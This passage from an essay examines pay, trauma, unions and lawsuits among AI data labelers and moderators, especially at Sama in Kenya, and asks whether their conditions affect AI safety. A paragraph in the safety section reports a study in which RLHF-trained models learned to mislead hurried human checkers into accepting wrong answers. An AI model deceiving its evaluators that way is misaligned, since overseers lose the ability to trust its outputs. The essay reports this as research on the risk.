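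Kenya's government has an incentive to protect outsourcing companies, because outsourcing brings jobs. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports that 35 technology workers have brought a legal challenge to a bill on business law, in which they say the president promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. However, a Kenyan court has ruled that outsourced workers can join unions and benefit from collective agreements, a decision that a trade union federation welcomed (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*).

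### Worker associations, and disputes in richer countries

Data workers have organized as well as sued. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators who had worked for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance formed what the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre calls Africa's first content moderators' union. The union later helped map the chains of subcontractors that connect workers in 39 African countries to clients including OpenAI. The map is useful because many workers don't know which company their work is for, so they can't complain to it.

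The Data Labelers Association, another Kenyan group, wants better pay and mental health care and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography, then worked a second job pretending to be an AI companion in sexual chats. He said in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) that he developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder and could no longer be intimate with his wife.

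Similar disputes have reached the United States, where the pay is much higher. In September 2025, *Wired* reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor whose raters evaluate Google's AI products, had laid off more than 200 people during a fight over pay and conditions. Two filed complaints with the federal labor board, alleging that the company had fired them unfairly. In a January 2025 lawsuit in California, six workers accused the data company Scale AI of failing to protect them from psychological harm when their tasks involved subjects such as suicide and child abuse. Scale said it gave people warnings, let them opt out and offered wellness programs.

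Experts earn far more but have little more job security. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys who teach and grade models. That is 200 times the $2 an hour that Sama's senior labelers could earn. Most of these experts are also contractors, and a developer can end a project overnight. In late 2025 the recruiting company Mercor closed a project for Meta that paid thousands of people $21 an hour, then offered many of them similar work at $16.

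### How much of this work AI now does

AI has replaced some human labeling of harmful text. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) trained a model to be harmless using written principles and an AI system's judgments of which answers followed them, though people still judged which answers were helpful. Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) found that people considered 88% of answers harmless when the model was trained on AI feedback, compared with 76% when it was trained on human feedback.

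AI feedback would spare people from reading thousands of descriptions of abuse, but it would also eliminate their jobs. People still have to write the principles, check the AI judge against human opinions, and look for failures it can't recognize. Developers don't publish what share of their feedback comes from people, so outsiders can't measure how much human feedback AI has replaced.

Demand seems to be moving toward specialists and records of real work. Surge AI, a data company, buys the archives of failed businesses to build simulated workplaces where AI agents practice, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a news summary. But specialists can still lose their jobs. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, reports that Scale AI recently laid off dozens of employees who worked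 on data for leading labs. In Kenya, Koebler found that nearly everyone he spoke to had done labeling or moderation or knew someone who had, which suggests that low-paid work was still common in early 2026.

### Could bad working conditions make AI less safe?

No prominent catastrophic risk framework treats data workers' conditions as a risk factor. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper and colleagues, 2023) probably comes closest. It reviews training that rewards a model for answers people prefer, and warns that raters make mistakes when they lack time or attention and that paying them per example encourages them to cut corners. But it treats these problems as some of many flaws in a training method, and doesn't estimate how much safer models would be if raters had better working conditions.

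Sama's workers told Perrigo they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Passages could run to well over 1,000 words, which take most people about four minutes just to read. Sama put the requirement at 70 passages, which allows almost eight minutes each. Google's raters have complained of similar pressure. One told the *Guardian* in 2025 that the time allowed for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. Google said that ratings don't directly affect its models.

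There is good evidence that people under time pressure miss a model's errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's work. After the model was trained with human feedback, people wrongly accepted its incorrect answers about 24% more often on reading questions and 18% more often on programming problems, though the model was no better at the tasks. But the experiment tested the effect of training, so it doesn't show how many more errors people would have caught with more time.

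The evidence on whether higher pay improves the quality of data work is mixed. *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (Mason and Watts, 2009) found that higher pay led online workers to do more work, but not better work. A 2015 study by Litman and others found that higher pay improved the quality of data from workers in India but not in the United States. Neither study tested people who train modern AI models. Pay alone may matter less than time, clear instructions and someone to answer questions. A Sama labeler once asked OpenAI how to classify a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous, and the document records no reply.

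**Raters who use chatbots.** In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated from a sample of only 44 people that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used a language model for a summarizing task. Their larger follow-up put the figure at about 30%. Asking people not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste roughly halved that figure. In a 2025 study by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 34% of survey participants said they had used AI to help answer open-ended questions.

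None of these figures measures how often paid raters use AI to judge other AI, and there doesn't seem to be a good public estimate. People may be less tempted to use a chatbot when they only have to choose between two answers. But AI has become far more capable since 2023, which makes its use harder to detect.

Secret use of AI is worse than the open use of AI feedback, because the developer thinks it is getting independent human opinions. Suppose three raters judge each answer, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the developer takes the majority view. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time:

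3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three data workers all rely on the same chatbot's answers, and those answers are wrong 10% of the time, the majority answer is also wrong 10% of the time. The developer then gains no accuracy by paying three people instead of one.

**Distressed testers.** Developers also employ "red teamers", who try to make a model produce harmful output so that the developer can fix the problem. Some spend their days imagining how an abuser or a terrorist would use the model. Pendse and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that employers should treat testers' mental health as a workplace safety issue. They draw lessons from other distressing jobs, such as acting and war photography.

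The harm is well documented among content moderators. The *Guardian* reported in December 2024 that a Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 of the moderators suing Meta. They had volunteered to be assessed for the lawsuit, so the figure doesn't measure how common PTSD is among moderators in general, but it is much stronger evidence than interviews with four people.

Testing can be less harmful than this. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic had 324 people attack its models, warned them about the content and let them avoid subjects they found too upsetting. It reported that they generally enjoyed the work. They could also stop whenever they liked, unlike workers who have quotas to meet and families to support.

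There is no good direct evidence that distress makes red teamers find fewer dangerous behaviors, but it plausibly does. PTSD can impair concentration, which could lead testers to miss failures, and experienced testers may quit. Researchers could compare how many planted flaws testers find before and after long exposure to disturbing content, though they would need to avoid harming the testers.

Data workers often see a model's failures before anyone else does, but those who fear losing their jobs or have signed strict non-disclosure agreements may not report them. In February 2026, Sama workers described seeing private and sexual footage from Meta's smart glasses. Meta ended its contract with Sama about two months later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). A workers' group claims that the real reason was that workers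 had spoken out. Meta has not directly addressed that claim, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired*. The timing doesn't prove retaliation, but other workers could reasonably conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

The workers' accounts also led to privacy inquiries in the United Kingdom and Kenya, so their speaking out was useful to the public. Reporting inside a company can work too. Sama says its East African team raised concerns about the illegal images and executives stopped the project immediately. There seems to be no public case of a data worker staying silent about a catastrophic danger. Still, letting contractors report safety problems without risking their jobs would take little effort, but California removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections.

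All four routes make it somewhat more likely that a model will behave badly, but none leads clearly to catastrophe. Developers also depend less on low-paid labelers for the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic trained its 2025 filters against weapons misuse mostly on AI-written examples, then offered outside testers up to $15,000 to defeat them. If those testers are well paid and the labels come from AI, raising wages in Nairobi would do little to prevent a bioweapon attack. The stronger concern is that hurried human ratings could teach a model a general tendency to deceive people, a risk that depends more on the pace of the work than on the country where it is done.

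### Whether safety is the right reason to care

One possible objection is that the effect on AI is irrelevant, because underpaying and traumatizing people is a labor problem regardless. Employers also owe decent conditions to workers in a fish-packing plant, where the work poses no existential risk. This is a good reason to improve data workers' conditions without waiting for evidence about safety. It also justifies leaving data work out of catastrophic risk frameworks, if labor law protects these workers in practice.

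Legal protection has come slowly at best for data workers in Kenya. They have spent years establishing that they can sue Meta at all, and the contractor is now being liquidated. The countries where developers are based could help by requiring those companies to check conditions at their suppliers, or by making them liable for unpaid wages and medical care when a contractor fails.

Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, defended low pay by saying that paying substantially more would "distort local labor markets", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. An extra $2 an hour for three dozen people would not have noticeably affected Nairobi's labor market, though a very large employer might have to consider such effects. Concern about wages is also no reason to deny anyone adequate counseling.

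A deeper objection is that valuing workers for the quality of their data misdescribes what is wrong with mistreating them. OpenAI got a usable detector from Sama's workers. If their labels were accurate, the safety argument gives no reason to improve their conditions, yet the man with recurring visions was harmed just as badly. The argument also allows the wrong remedies, since a developer could improve its data by monitoring workers more closely, dismissing anyone whose accuracy fell after months of reading about abuse, or replacing them all with AI. Each might make the model safer while leaving the workers worse off, and none would pay for anyone's treatment.

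Advocates can still argue that better working conditions make AI safer where this is true, since a developer that ignores a labor complaint may respond to one about its data. But this argument supports only the improvements that make the data better. The case for compensating Sama's former workers depends on what happened to them, regardless of how useful their labels were.
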